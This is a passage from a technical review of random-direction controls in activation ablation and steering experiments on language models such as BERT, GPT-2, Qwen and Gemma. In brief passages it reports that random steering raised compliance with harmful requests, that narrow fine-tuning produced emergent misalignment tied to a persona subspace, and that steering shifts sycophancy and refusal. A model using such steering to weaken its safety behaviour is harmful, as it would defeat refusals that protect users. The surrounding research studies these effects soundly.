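In two of the three INLP comparisons, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property. By Elazar and colleagues' rule, those two results are no evidence that BERT uses the information. With mean projection and LEACE, removing the property did more damage for all three properties, because removing a few dozen random directions did almost nothing.

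Geometry explains why the random edits did so much damage in the INLP comparisons. Projecting out k random directions from a 768-dimensional space leaves, on average, a fraction 1 − k/768 of a vector's squared length. The cosine similarity between the edited vector and the original is therefore about

√(1 − k/768)

For 765 random directions, the predicted similarity is 0.06, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured 0.05. INLP also removed 765 directions for the same property, but it left a similarity of 0.37 because many of its directions overlapped. The random edit therefore destroyed more of the activation, even though both edits removed the same number of directions. For grammatical relations, the random edit removed 779 directions, which is more than the space has dimensions, so it probably left nothing of the activation. BERT's accuracy of 4.67% would then come from guessing the same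 common token every time.

The mismatch is reversed for mean projection, which was a larger edit than its random control. On grammatical relations, it left a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the original activations, while the control left 0.97. This difference in size is unlikely to be the only reason mean projection did more damage. Removing 240 random directions also left a similarity of 0.83, yet BERT still predicted 90% of words correctly, compared with 79% after mean projection. The direction of the edit clearly mattered for LEACE too, since it reduced accuracy to 71% on the 45 parts of speech while leaving a similarity of 0.95.

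Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave BERT the correct labels after removing each property and retrained its output layer. If the missing property caused the damage, this should restore accuracy. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE but only to 87% after INLP, which suggests that INLP had removed other useful information.

The original INLP result for the 45 parts of speech did not replicate. Elazar and colleagues had removed 585 directions, and removing random directions instead left an accuracy of 56%. In the repeat, INLP needed 765 directions, and random removal left 5%. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the larger number of directions to random factors in INLP's training. The conclusion changed mainly because random removal did much more damage in the repeat.

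### Random directions can change behaviour

A random edit can also change the measured behaviour without obviously damaging the output. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) found this in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* when they steered stories written by the open model OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct. They trained a probe to predict whether the next event in a story would be social, meaning it would change a relationship or a character's place in a group. They then added the probe's direction to the activations or subtracted it throughout generation, and used another language model to label the events in the finished stories.

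The control was one random vector of the same length as the probe's direction and perpendicular to it. Each condition had 100 stories at each of six strengths. The table shows the average share of social events at the two highest strengths.

| Edit | Strength 16 | Strength 32 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 41.0% |
| Probe direction added | 56.6% | 67.1% |
| Probe direction subtracted | 15.1% | 8.3% |
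| Random direction added | 32.9% | 33.2% |

The random direction lowered the share of social events by 6.6 percentage points at strength 16 and 7.8 at strength 32, and both 95% confidence intervals excluded zero. The stories still looked normal, and of the 100 written with the random vector at strength 32, the labelling model flagged one for disruptive repetition and none for incoherence. Checking that the text remains fluent therefore can't replace a random control.

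The probe's direction had a much larger effect. At strength 32, adding it raised the share by 26.1 points and subtracting it lowered the share by 32.7, so the directional part is 29.4 points and the common part is −3.3. At strength 16, they are 20.7 and −3.6. The common part could be slightly negative because steering generally tends to reduce social events, which would also explain some of the random vector's effect.

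The random vector might instead have happened to point away from social events. Jung and colleagues could not distinguish these explanations with only one random vector, and they call it a limited control. Subtracting the same vector as well would have helped.

The choice of baseline also changes the size of the measured effect. At strength 16, adding the probe's direction raised the share by 17.1 points compared with no steering, but by 23.7 compared with random steering. Subtracting it lowered the share by 24.4 points compared with no steering, but by only 17.8 compared with random steering. Both baselines support the same conclusion here, but an effect of five or six points would have been hard to interpret.

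A smaller trial with Gemma-4-31B shows how a direction can have a larger effect than a random one without controlling the intended behaviour. At strength 16, adding and subtracting the probe's direction both lowered the social score by 23.7 points, because every story degenerated into text with no recognisable events. The random vector caused no such collapse, so the size of the edit cannot explain the damage. Gemma was unusually sensitive to the probe's direction, but neither adding nor subtracting it steered the stories towards more social events.

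*Many Are My Names* (2026) compared sparse autoencoder features that affect a model's "Assistant" persona with 50 random directions at each of three layers. Between 40% and 72% of the random directions passed the filter for selecting features with effects worth analysing. Some gave the text a mood, such as "melancholic" or "atmospheric", and others introduced arbitrary concepts, such as "Burdens". None brought out the Assistant persona. Because many random directions have some effect, the comparison that matters is whether they reproduce the particular behaviour under study.

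Steering in random directions can also make a model less safe. *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that it raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%.

### When the control is too easy to beat

Other studies have found random directions close to neutral. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), for example, three kinds of control all had average effects near zero. When controls have so little average effect, a large gap between signal and control is easy to obtain, and its size can be misleading.

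*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) measured how well a model's activations separated examples of a concept from other examples, then projected out either the concept's direction or a random one. Across 472 combinations of concept and model, removing the concept's direction reduced the separation by 66.3% on average. The paper reports that this was about 2,550 times the median effect of removing a random direction.

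Most of that ratio follows from the number of dimensions. In d dimensions, a random direction contains on average 1/d of a vector's squared length, and the random reductions were at this chance level. In a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, any direction that accounts for 66.3% of the separation will exceed chance by a factor of about 0.663 × 4,096 ≈ 2,700. The control confirms that the method found the concept's direction, but a wider model would give a larger ratio even if the concept mattered no more to its behaviour.

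The gap can be just as clear when the measure is the model's answer. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) took 72 altered prompts that a model got wrong and moved an activation halfway towards its value on the original prompt. This corrected 51.4% of the failures, compared with 2.8% for random changes of the same length. The size of the change alone cannot explain this result. But the successful edit also restored half of the activation's difference between a failing run and a working one, which a random vector has almost no chance of doing.

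### Matching the shape of real activations

A random vector may have little effect because it points in directions along which real activations vary little. A model's activations vary much more along some directions than others, whereas an isotropic random vector favours no direction.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, compared isotropic random directions, which are equally likely to point any way, with more realistic ones. To make a realistic direction, they generated random vectors with the same mean and covariance (how the entries vary together) as GPT-2 small's real activations, then took the difference between two of them. Edits along these directions changed the model's predictions more than isotropic edits of the same length.

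Sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly. Earlier work had found that replacing an activation with its reconstruction changed GPT-2's output much more than moving it the same distance in an isotropic random direction, and researchers had called the errors pathological. With realistic random directions, which are a better control, the two effects were generally much closer, although the match varied by layer.

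All the types of individual sparse autoencoder features that Lee and Heimersheim tested had more effect than isotropic random directions, but some had less effect than realistic random directions. Researchers who used only the isotropic control would have concluded that GPT-2 was especially sensitive to all of these feature types.

A random control can also be too strong. In *Interim research report*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) moved activations from their original value x towards a random target r. This edit has direction r − x, so it removes part of the original activation as well as adding something random. Lee and Heimersheim found that such edits change the output more than comparable edits without the −x. Heimersheim later became less confident in one of the earlier report's main results, that GPT-2 is more sensitive to movement towards another real activation than towards a random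 one. In the newer study, a random baseline built from real activations had almost the same effect as one built from realistic random vectors.

### Activation plateaus

The earlier report's other main result is that real activations sit on activation plateaus, regions where small changes barely affect the output. Heimersheim and Mendel rotated activations near the start of GPT-2 small towards random targets while keeping their length fixed. The model's predictions hardly changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, by which point the activation had moved by 68% of its length. When they started from a random activation instead of a real one, the predictions began to change immediately.

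In *Activation plateaus* (2025), Shinkle and Heimersheim gradually changed an early activation in GPT-2 Large from its value on one prompt to its value on another that differed only in the last word. For some pairs of prompts, the output stayed close to the first prompt's output for much of the way, then switched quickly to the second's and stayed there. The switch was sharper when more layers separated the edit from the measurement. These plateaus disappeared when the researchers held the MLP outputs fixed, but fixing the attention outputs made little difference.

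*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found no stable regions in untrained models. The regions' boundaries became sharper with training and with model size, so a small random edit may be a weaker control in a large model than in a small one.

In the GPT-2 experiments on signals between attention heads, local edits generally rotated the activation by less than 2.6 degrees. If plateaus of similar width surround those activations, most random edits of that size will do very little, so their weak effect is not surprising. A signal edit that has a clear effect at such a small angle is still informative.

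### Feature-specific error correction

One explanation for plateaus is that the model corrects errors. Many researchers think language models represent more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. The feature directions then can't all be perpendicular, so each active feature produces small false readings of others. To compute with these features, the model has to ignore the small false readings while still responding to real ones.

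Suppose a model has 768 perpendicular features, and a change in a feature affects the model's output only if it is at least 0.5. An edit of length 1 along a single feature exceeds this threshold. A random edit of length 1 changes a typical feature by only 1/√768 ≈ 0.036, which is too small to affect the output. A random edit would need a length of about 14 to move a typical feature past the threshold.

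Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, looked for this kind of selectivity in real models. They rotated an early activation towards a chosen direction and recorded the angle at which a late activation had changed by a set amount. They then did the same for mixtures of two directions. If x and y are the amounts of each direction in a mixture, and x₀ and y₀ are the amounts needed when each acts alone, the mixtures that just reach the threshold satisfy

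(x / x₀)^p + (y / y₀)^p = 1

The exponent p describes how mixing directions affects the edit length needed to reach the threshold. Once each direction is rescaled by its own threshold, only the length of the edit matters at p = 2. Above 2, a mixture has to be longer than an edit along either direction alone. For an equal mixture, the required length increases by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p), which is 1.05 for p = 2.3 and 1.12 for p = 3. If each direction had an independent threshold, the factor would be 1.41.

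The main experiment tested several kinds of direction in Gemma-2-9B. Contrastive directions are the average difference between activations on matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Their median exponent was 2.30 and their mean was 2.42 (95% confidence interval 2.29 to 2.62). The mean was 2.28 for sparse autoencoder features and 2.03 for isotropic random directions.

The most demanding control was the random-difference direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim averaged 30 differences between activations, as they did for contrastive directions, but paired the prompts at random. These directions have the covariance of real activations but don't represent a shared concept. Their mean exponent was 2.05, so neither the averaging nor the covariance explains the higher value for contrastive directions. *SteerCheck* (2026) uses a related control that keeps the matched pairs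 but randomises the sign of each difference.

The result for contrastive directions held in all six models tested, which had 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. It also held when the researchers changed the layer, the source of the text or the measure of the response. As they rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell from about 2.4 to 2.0. In a small artificial network whose true features they knew, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4, and it also fell as the directions moved away from those features. The exponents in language models may therefore be lower partly because contrastive directions only approximate the features the models use.

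The preference for single directions is consistent but small, since an exponent of 2.3 means that an equal mixture needs only about 5% more length. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also suggest another possible explanation, that models may pull unusual activations back towards their normal range without correcting individual features. A high exponent isn't enough to identify a feature either. In preliminary searches for directions with the highest exponents, they found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

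## What must a random control hold fixed?

A random control is most informative when it differs from the tested edit almost only in direction. This is hard to achieve because choosing a random direction usually changes the size of the edit too.

### How little a random direction removes

The cosine between a random unit direction and an activation h typically has size 1/√d. If we rotate the axes so that h lies along the first one, the cosine is the direction's first entry. The squares of the direction's d entries add up to one and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. Projecting out the direction removes a share of h's squared length equal to the squared cosine, which averages 1/d for any activation.

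In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, the typical cosine is 0.036 and the average share removed is 0.13%. If a signal holds 2% of the squared length of an activation whose length is 100, the signal's length is √(0.02 × 100²) ≈ 14.1.

| Edit | Distance moved | Length afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the signal | 14.1 | 99.0 |
| Double the signal | 14.1 | 103.0 |
| Remove a random direction | 3.6 | 99.9 |
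| Add a random vector as long as the signal | 14.1 | 101.0 |

Removing the signal moves the activation about four times as far as removing a random direction, and takes away 15 times as much squared length. If the harm from a small edit grows with the square of its size, the signal could appear 15 times as important even if both directions mattered equally. Doubling the activation's component along a random direction has the same problem, because it also moves the activation by only 3.6. A norm-matched random boost avoids the problem because the researcher sets its length.

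The gap grows with model width. With 5,120 dimensions, removing a signal that holds 2% of an activation's squared length moves the activation ten times as far as removing a random direction. *Geometric Evolution Maps* checked this pattern in 29 models with widths (d) from 512 to 5,120. In every model, the average effect of random removal was within a factor of four of 1/d. Since the ratio of concept to random effects grows with width, the paper relies instead on the finding that the concept direction had a larger effect than all ten random directions in every comparison.

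Directions learned from data tend to account for much more of the variance in activations than random directions do. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), a direction trained to predict state-of-mind scores accounted for 1.63% to 4.82% of the variance in five sets of representations. Random directions accounted for 0.049% to 0.259% on average, so the trained direction accounted for at least six times as much.

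The mismatch makes some results harder to interpret. Fine-tuning a model on bad data from one narrow area, such as reckless medical advice, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found a small subspace associated with a reckless persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and projected it out throughout such fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Projecting out a random subspace of the same dimension at the same layers left the share at 27.5%.

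In that model's 5,120-dimensional residual stream, eight random directions would hold only about 0.16% of an activation's squared length. Nadaf notes that the control did not match the share removed. The control shows that projection alone doesn't prevent misalignment, but removing an equally large, unrelated part of the activation might also have some effect. Nadaf's reverse experiment controls better for size. Adding the persona subspace to the original model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%, while a random vector of the same length produced none at any strength tested.

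A small random removal can still change what a model writes. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), removing one random direction at all 80 layers changed 42 of 50 completions in one test and 44 of 50 in another. The number of completions showing the behaviour under study went from 21 to 19 in the first test and stayed at 23 in the second. The changed completions show that the random removal affected the output, but not that it was comparable in size to the targeted edit, because one changed word early in a completion can alter everything after it.

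### Matching the size of a removal

One remedy is to subtract a random vector of the same length as the signal. This matches the distance moved but isn't really a removal. In the example, the activation's strength along a random direction is typically about 3.6, positive or negative. Subtracting 14.1 leaves a large negative value that the model may never produce there. The control therefore tests for harm from a disturbance of this length, rather than from losing this much information.

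A control can instead match the share of an activation's squared length that the signal edit removes, by removing more random directions. In 768 dimensions, about 15 random directions hold 2% of the squared length. The control then removes more directions than the signal edit does, which matters little at 15 but can matter a great deal at higher numbers. *Refit the Probe* (2026) removed up to 256 directions from a 768-dimensional layer of Pythia-160M. On a parity task, which asks whether a count is odd or even, removing random directions caused a relative drop in performance of 0.024, compared with 0.71 for directions found by probes. On a task with nested brackets, the drop from removing random directions reached 0.418. Because the effect can vary this much between tasks, researchers need to run the control on the task they are studying.

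A third option is to remove something else that the model uses about as much. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studied how often a model corrected itself after steering had disrupted its answer. The researchers ablated 26 sparse autoencoder features associated with self-correction, then three random sets of 26 features matched for how often and how strongly they were active. Ablating the self-correction features lowered the rate of self-correction from 3.8% to 2.8%, while ablating the matched sets gave 4.2%, a rise within the margin of error. Both kinds of ablation had similar effects on the quality of the first attempt, so general damage is a less likely explanation for the drop. The drop is only one percentage point, but this control matches the removed activity much better than a random direction would.

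### Equal lengths, different effects

Two edits of the same length can have different effects on an activation's length and direction. An ablation always shortens the activation, because the component it removes points partly in the same direction as the activation. A random vector is almost perpendicular to the activation, so adding or subtracting it mainly rotates the activation and slightly lengthens it.

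Ablating a signal that holds a share s of an activation's squared length moves the activation back towards zero by s times its length and sideways by √(s(1 − s)) times its length. If the share is 2%, an activation of length 100 moves back by 2 and sideways by 14, so a random vector of length 14.1 is a close match. If the share is half, the activation moves back by 50 and sideways by 50, whereas a random vector of the same length as the ablated signal would move it sideways by about 71 and hardly back. A researcher can correct this mismatch by giving the random edit the same backward movement as the ablation and choosing only the sideways direction at random.

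In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) compared the effects of two edits that move an activation by the same distance: rotating it in a random direction without changing its length, and making it longer or shorter without rotating it. They applied each edit at every token in layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, where activations typically had lengths of 15 to 25, and measured language-modelling loss, which rises as a model's predictions of the next token get worse.

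| Distance moved at each layer | Rise in loss from rescaling | Rise in loss from rotation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | 42.9 |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 | 1.4 |

The ratio shrinks for large edits because both kinds of edit approach the worst loss the model is likely to reach. The result also depends on the measure. Rotation damaged general prediction far more than rescaling did, but at a distance of 5 it lowered accuracy at choosing verbs that agree with their subjects only from 89.5% to 87.9%, while rescaling lowered it to 69.1%.

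The loss result reversed in TinyLlama, where rescaling did about five times as much damage as rotation for small edits. Vardhan and Teja suspect this is because TinyLlama uses RMSNorm while Pythia uses layer normalisation, but the models differ in other ways too. Edits that start with equal lengths can also produce changes of different sizes in later layers. After edits of length 5 in Pythia-410M, rotated activations were 123.8 from their original values by the final layer, and rescaled ones were 38.9. Length is therefore a useful way to match edits where a researcher makes them, but it doesn't guarantee that they disturb the model equally.

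Ablation and boosting may differ in the same way. Lee and Heimersheim found in 2024 that edits have larger effects when they subtract part of the original activation. They suggest that this may be related to an earlier finding that ablating a feature changes the output much more than doubling it does.

Much of a steering vector's length can also be irrelevant to its effect. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, steered models between multiple-choice answers about social norms. They estimated which directions most affected the choice of answer letter and kept only the part of the steering vector that lay in the most influential ones, at most 16. This part held 15.4% of the vector's squared length but produced 96.3% of its effect on the preference for a particular letter. In models of this size, 16 directions hold only about 0.4% of a random vector's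 squared length. A random vector of equal length therefore has a much smaller component in the directions that most affect the answer. This difference is part of what makes the steering vector special, but it also means that vectors of equal length can differ greatly in influence.

Matching lengths also doesn't make the edits realistic. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested steering vectors for translating words and changing verb tense. The vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in activation in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. At natural lengths, they had little effect. At the same large size, Llama responded selectively to the task's own vector. In Qwen, three other structured directions worked as well or better, but a random one was weaker, so a random control alone would have made the task's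 vector look specific to its task.

### Matching normal activity

Matching the covariance of real activations also changes how much variance is removed by ablating a random direction. Suppose ten directions in a 768-dimensional space together hold half the variance, and the rest is spread evenly. An isotropic random direction captures 0.13% of the variance on average. A direction drawn with the same covariance as the activations tends to align more with the ten dominant directions and captures roughly 2.5%. This makes it a much fairer comparison for a signal that holds 2% of the variance.

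A related control uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions along which activations vary most, then picks random directions within the subspace they span, called the dominant subspace. If ablating or boosting a signal has a larger effect than doing the same to these random directions, the effect is not due only to the signal lying where activations vary a lot.

A control that matches covariance can still miss the directions in which the model is most easily disturbed, because these may not be the directions with the most variance. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) compared the 15 directions with the most variance in a Qwen model with the 15 along which a measure of its behaviour curved most sharply. The subspaces spanned by the two sets had an average cosine similarity of 0.077, about as low as for random subspaces.

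The control should also act at the same layer, on the same tokens and through the same component. Layers differ in how much later computation can amplify or counteract an edit, and activation norms grow with depth. Franco and Crovella went further by drawing their random directions from the head that reads the signal.

| What the control matches | What it helps rule out | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
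| Number of directions | Damage from projecting out a subspace of this size | Share of the activation removed |
| Length of the edit | An effect of distance alone | Sensitivity of the model to the direction |
| Location | An effect of the layer, token or component | Everything about the direction itself |
| Share of the activation removed | Losing any equally large part of the activation | What that part contributes |
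| Covariance | An effect of moving as activations normally vary | Sensitivity and meaning |
| Dominant subspace | An effect shared by the main directions of variation | Which direction within the subspace matters |
| Construction from shuffled labels | An effect of the examples and the averaging method | Overlap with the original direction |
| Off-target KL | An effect of changing the output by this much in general | Length, and effects that the chosen texts don't reveal |

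These requirements can conflict. Two directions of equal length usually produce different off-target KL, and scaling one to match the other's KL makes their lengths unequal.

### Matching the disturbance to unrelated text

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If p is the model's original distribution over next tokens and q is its distribution after the edit,

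KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p / q)

The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, changing a 50:50 choice to 71:29 gives a KL of about 0.1. Off-target KL is the average KL on text unrelated to the behaviour under study.

*SteerCheck* matches controls this way because vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. For a small steering vector cv, where v is the direction and c its strength,

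off-target KL ≈ ½c² vᵀFv

change in behaviour ≈ c (v · ∇s)

F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how quickly the output probabilities change as the activation moves in each direction. The score s measures the behaviour, and its gradient ∇s is the direction in which it rises fastest. For a fixed off-target KL of κ, the two formulas combine to give

change in behaviour ≈ √(2κ) × (v · ∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

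Suppose two directions each raise the behaviour score by 0.5 per unit of strength, but vᵀFv is 0.04 for the first and 0.01 for the second. At a strength of 2, both raise the score by 1, with off-target KLs of 0.08 and 0.02. The second direction can reach a strength of 4, where it raises the score by 2, before it disturbs predictions on unrelated text as much as the first does at 2. A comparison at equal length would miss this difference.

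With this method, a direction that barely affects the chosen texts needs a large strength to reach the target, which may push activations far outside their normal range. The match also depends on which texts the researchers choose and how many tokens they measure.

### Three families of random directions

The main *SteerCheck* experiment concerned sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The researchers used contrastive activation addition (CAA), which steers with the average difference between the activations for two opposing sets of answers. They applied the vector at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B and measured how much it changed the logit difference between a desired and an undesired answer on 128 questions.

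They compared CAA with 320 directions from each of three families: isotropic, PCA and sign-randomised. The PCA family lay within the eight directions along which activations varied most. For the sign-randomised family, they chose at random which activation in each pair of examples to subtract from the other, then averaged the differences as before. They set the strength of every direction so that off-target KL was between 0.09 and 0.11, using only neutral prompts, so the behaviour scores couldn't influence the choice.

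CAA changed the logit difference by 4.23 on average.

| | Isotropic | PCA | Sign-randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect that 95% of draws fell below | 2.35 | 3.84 | 4.12 |
| Draws with a larger effect than CAA | 0 of 320 | 0 of 320 | 4 of 320 |
| Adjusted p-value | 0.0094 | 0.0094 | 0.0156 |
| Standard deviation of cosine with CAA | 0.014 | 0.338 | 0.577 |
| Draws with a cosine of at least 0.5 | 0% | 7.8% | 25.3% |

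The p-values are corrected for three comparisons. The researchers had set the threshold at 0.01 in advance, so CAA passed against the first two families and failed against the third. CAA would have passed if only two sign-randomised draws had been above it.

The spread of the isotropic cosines matches the expected value of 1/√5,120, or 0.014. For the PCA family, the standard deviation would be about 1/√8, or 0.354, if all of CAA lay in the eight-dimensional subspace. The measured 0.338 implies that roughly nine-tenths of CAA's squared length lies there, so this family is necessarily related to CAA.

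Isotropic directions raised the score by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of CAA's effect. If their effects were proportional to their alignment with the score's gradient, the average would be close to zero, since a direction and its opposite are equally likely. The average must therefore come mostly from the common part of the effect, which keeps its sign when the edit is reversed. General disturbance apparently made this model less likely to agree with the user. CAA raised the score by 4.23 and its reverse changed it by −3.90, so CAA's directional part is 4.07 and its common part only 0.17. Subtracting the random average from CAA's effect would therefore probably remove too much.

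### Why shuffled directions resemble the original

Flipping signs at random makes the pairs mostly cancel, but the small remainder often points along the same line as the original direction, either the same way or the opposite way. Scaling the remainder back up then restores much of the original edit.

Suppose there are 100 pairs, and each difference between activations has length 10, with a component of 6 along the average direction. The original average has length about 6, because the other parts largely cancel. If the signs are flipped at random before averaging, the parts along the average direction mostly cancel too, leaving a typical component of 6/√100 = 0.6. The whole shuffled vector has a typical length of 10/√100 = 1, so its typical cosine with the original is 0.6. With 400 pairs, the component falls to 0.3 and the length to 0.5, so the cosine is still 0.6.

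In general, if d_i is the difference for pair i and u is the original direction with length one,

standard deviation of the cosine ≈ A = rms(d_i · u) / rms(‖d_i‖)

where rms is the root mean square over pairs. A measures how much of a typical pair's difference lies along the average direction. For the main experiment, it was 0.606, close to the measured spread of 0.577. *SteerCheck* calculated the same quantities for 21 combinations of dataset, model and layer, all from two related Qwen series. A predicted the spread well, with a correlation of 0.979, and the spread was never below 0.440. A cleaner, more consistent set of examples makes the problem worse, since it puts more of each difference along the average direction.

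The four sign-randomised draws that beat CAA were close to copies of it, with cosines of 0.80 to 0.93. The p-value is valid however similar the draws are, provided that swapping the members of a pair would make no difference when the intended association is absent, an assumption called exchangeability. But because many draws differ little from CAA, the test is weak at distinguishing CAA from directions that do differ from it. The experiment therefore did not establish that CAA was specific, but it did not show that CAA was unspecific either.

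Shuffling also can't show whether CAA affects sycophancy or a general preference for "No". In the examples used to build CAA, the desired answer always began with "No" and the undesired one with "Yes", so swapping a pair reverses both truthfulness and the first word.

CAA also failed a stricter test based on its weakest results. Its seventh-smallest effect among the 128 questions was −1.5, no better than the random families' result. The researchers don't know how often this test would detect a real effect, so the failure is hard to interpret.

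A direction that made models continue English text in French passed the full set of tests in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A direction for reducing toxic language passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. However, slightly relaxing the exchangeability assumption was enough to overturn all three passes.

### How close must a direction be?

Since the researchers knew the cosine and effect of all 960 random directions, they could see how the effect changed with similarity to CAA.

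| Average cosine with CAA | Change in logit difference | Share of CAA's effect |
|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | −3.40 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −0.70 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 1.23 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 2.31 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 3.07 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 3.60 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 3.84 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 4.13 | 97% |
| 1.00 (CAA) | 4.23 | 100% |

Directions whose cosine with CAA was near 0 had 29% of CAA's effect. Those with a cosine near 0.30 had 73%, although only about 9% of such a vector's squared length lies along CAA. Their average effect, 3.07, was larger than the effect of 95% of isotropic directions. Beating isotropic controls therefore shows that CAA has a larger effect than nearly perpendicular directions, but a wide range of other directions would also pass this test.

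The table doesn't prove that overlap with CAA causes the larger effects. Almost all the directions with a cosine of 0.30 come from the PCA and sign-randomised families, which could influence the answer in other ways. An isotropic direction mixed with just enough CAA to reach 0.30 might have a smaller effect.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers set the similarity deliberately, measuring it against the behaviour's gradient instead of CAA. Raising the cosine with the gradient tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.20, multiplied the effect by only 2.5, from 1.70 to 4.27. This supports the view that effects level off as alignment grows. CAA had a cosine of only 0.154 with the gradient. The profile still covers one behaviour at one layer of one model, and the researchers decided to measure it after seeing the main results.

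### Reversing the user's opinion

To test whether steering made models more truthful or simply more argumentative, the researchers wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one with the user wrong and one with the user right. They tested Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite and scored the answers with two methods.

Steering raised the score for the correct answer in all four combinations of model and scoring method when the user was wrong, but only Qwen with one scoring method avoided an unacceptable loss when the user was right. The other three combinations showed the pattern expected if steering made the model more likely to contradict users, which would look like success in a test containing only mistaken users.

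Human ratings of the models' written answers reversed the ranking based on scores. When the user was wrong, steering raised DeepSeek's share of correct answers by 17.2 percentage points, with no loss when the user was right. Qwen's share rose by only 1.6 points, which was not statistically reliable. The steering vector's apparent effect therefore depended on the form of the answer.

The effect also transferred poorly to new data. On 1,024 new questions about factual claims, steering moved Qwen's average answer score the right way, and reversing the vector moved it the other way. DeepSeek did not pass this test, and steering in the intended direction made Gemma-3-27B's score worse. Accuracy didn't reliably improve in any of the three models.

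### The behaviour-capability frontier

The November 2026 study *How Far Can You Steer?* reports more favourable results for contrastive steering. It looked for the strongest steering that would leave a model's other abilities largely intact, which it calls the behaviour-capability frontier. It tested seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, in four chat models of seven to eight billion parameters.

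For each behaviour, the study first chose the layer where steering worked best. It then chose the strength that had the greatest effect while keeping the loss of accuracy on three general benchmarks within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The loss had to stay within the limit even at the pessimistic end of the 95% confidence interval. This gave 109 different interventions, some meant to increase a behaviour and others to decrease it.

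The average behavioural gain was almost the same on the test data (0.124), which used new questions, as on the data used for selection (0.125). Preserving other abilities was harder. With the strictest limit, only 9 of 24 interventions passed both the behaviour and benchmark tests on new data. With a limit of 3 points, 73% passed, and with a limit of 5 points, 77% passed.

The study compared each intervention with 20 directions from each of three random families. The last column shows how often the learned direction beat the 97.5th percentile of its controls.

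| Control | Average gain | Interventions that beat nearly all controls |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic, same length | 0.001 | 96% |
| Shuffled labels, same length | 0.001 | 72% |
| Isotropic, same off-target KL | 0.003 | 84% |

The last column shows that the three controls were not equally easy to beat, a difference that doesn't appear in the averages. In Llama 3.1, the learned direction clearly beat its shuffled controls in only 53% of interventions. The effects of shuffled directions varied widely but averaged almost zero, as expected if some pointed towards the learned direction and others away from it.

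The comparison also gives the learned direction an advantage, because the study chose each layer to suit that direction and didn't search for the best layer for the controls. Steering worked best about 35 to 52% of the way through three of the models, and 63 to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5. Testing on new questions prevents overfitting to the selection data but doesn't remove this advantage.

The gains also didn't always carry over to other tasks. Under the 3-point limit, accuracy on school mathematics problems, which the limit didn't cover, fell by 10 percentage points on average. In free text, steering moved sycophancy both ways as intended, but steering hallucination in either direction raised its average score from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a four-point scale. The study ran random controls only on two-choice questions, so it didn't test whether general disturbance caused that rise.

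### Can the two studies be compared?

The gain of 0.124 and *SteerCheck*'s effect of 4.23 are in different units. The first is a change in the probability of one of two answers, and the second is a change in a logit difference. If an answer starts at 50%, a gain of 0.124 corresponds to a change of about 0.51 in the logit difference. A change of 4.23 would raise the same answer's probability to 98.6%, a gain of 0.486. If the answer starts at 95%, no edit can raise its probability by more than 0.05. An exact conversion would need the starting probability for every question.

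Random directions had a larger average effect in *SteerCheck* than in *How Far Can You Steer?*, even after converting the results to the same units. *SteerCheck*'s isotropic directions changed the logit difference by an average of 1.12, which would be a probability gain of 0.25 from a starting point of 50%. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, the learned direction's average gain was half that, and the random controls averaged almost zero.

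Part of the difference may come from how the newer study calculates gains. When the aim is to reduce a behaviour, it reverses the sign of the change. Suppose a general disturbance raises the probability of sycophancy by 0.05 whichever way the vector points. The change counts as +0.05 when the aim is to increase sycophancy and −0.05 when the aim is to decrease it. These cancel when averaged, which hides the disturbance. *SteerCheck*'s main result includes the disturbance because it has only one aim.

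The edits probably differed in strength too. *SteerCheck* fixed the off-target KL at about 0.1 over 16 tokens of neutral text. The newer study used whatever KL its chosen steering produced on the next token of questions about other behaviours. Its benchmark limits also ruled out the most disruptive edits. "KL-matched" therefore means equal disturbance within each study, but not between them.

Rankings within each study are easier to compare because they don't depend on the units. In both studies, the learned direction beat isotropic directions most clearly and shuffled ones least clearly. So a learned direction that has beaten only isotropic controls has passed the easiest of these comparisons.

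## How large must an effect be, and how is its size measured?

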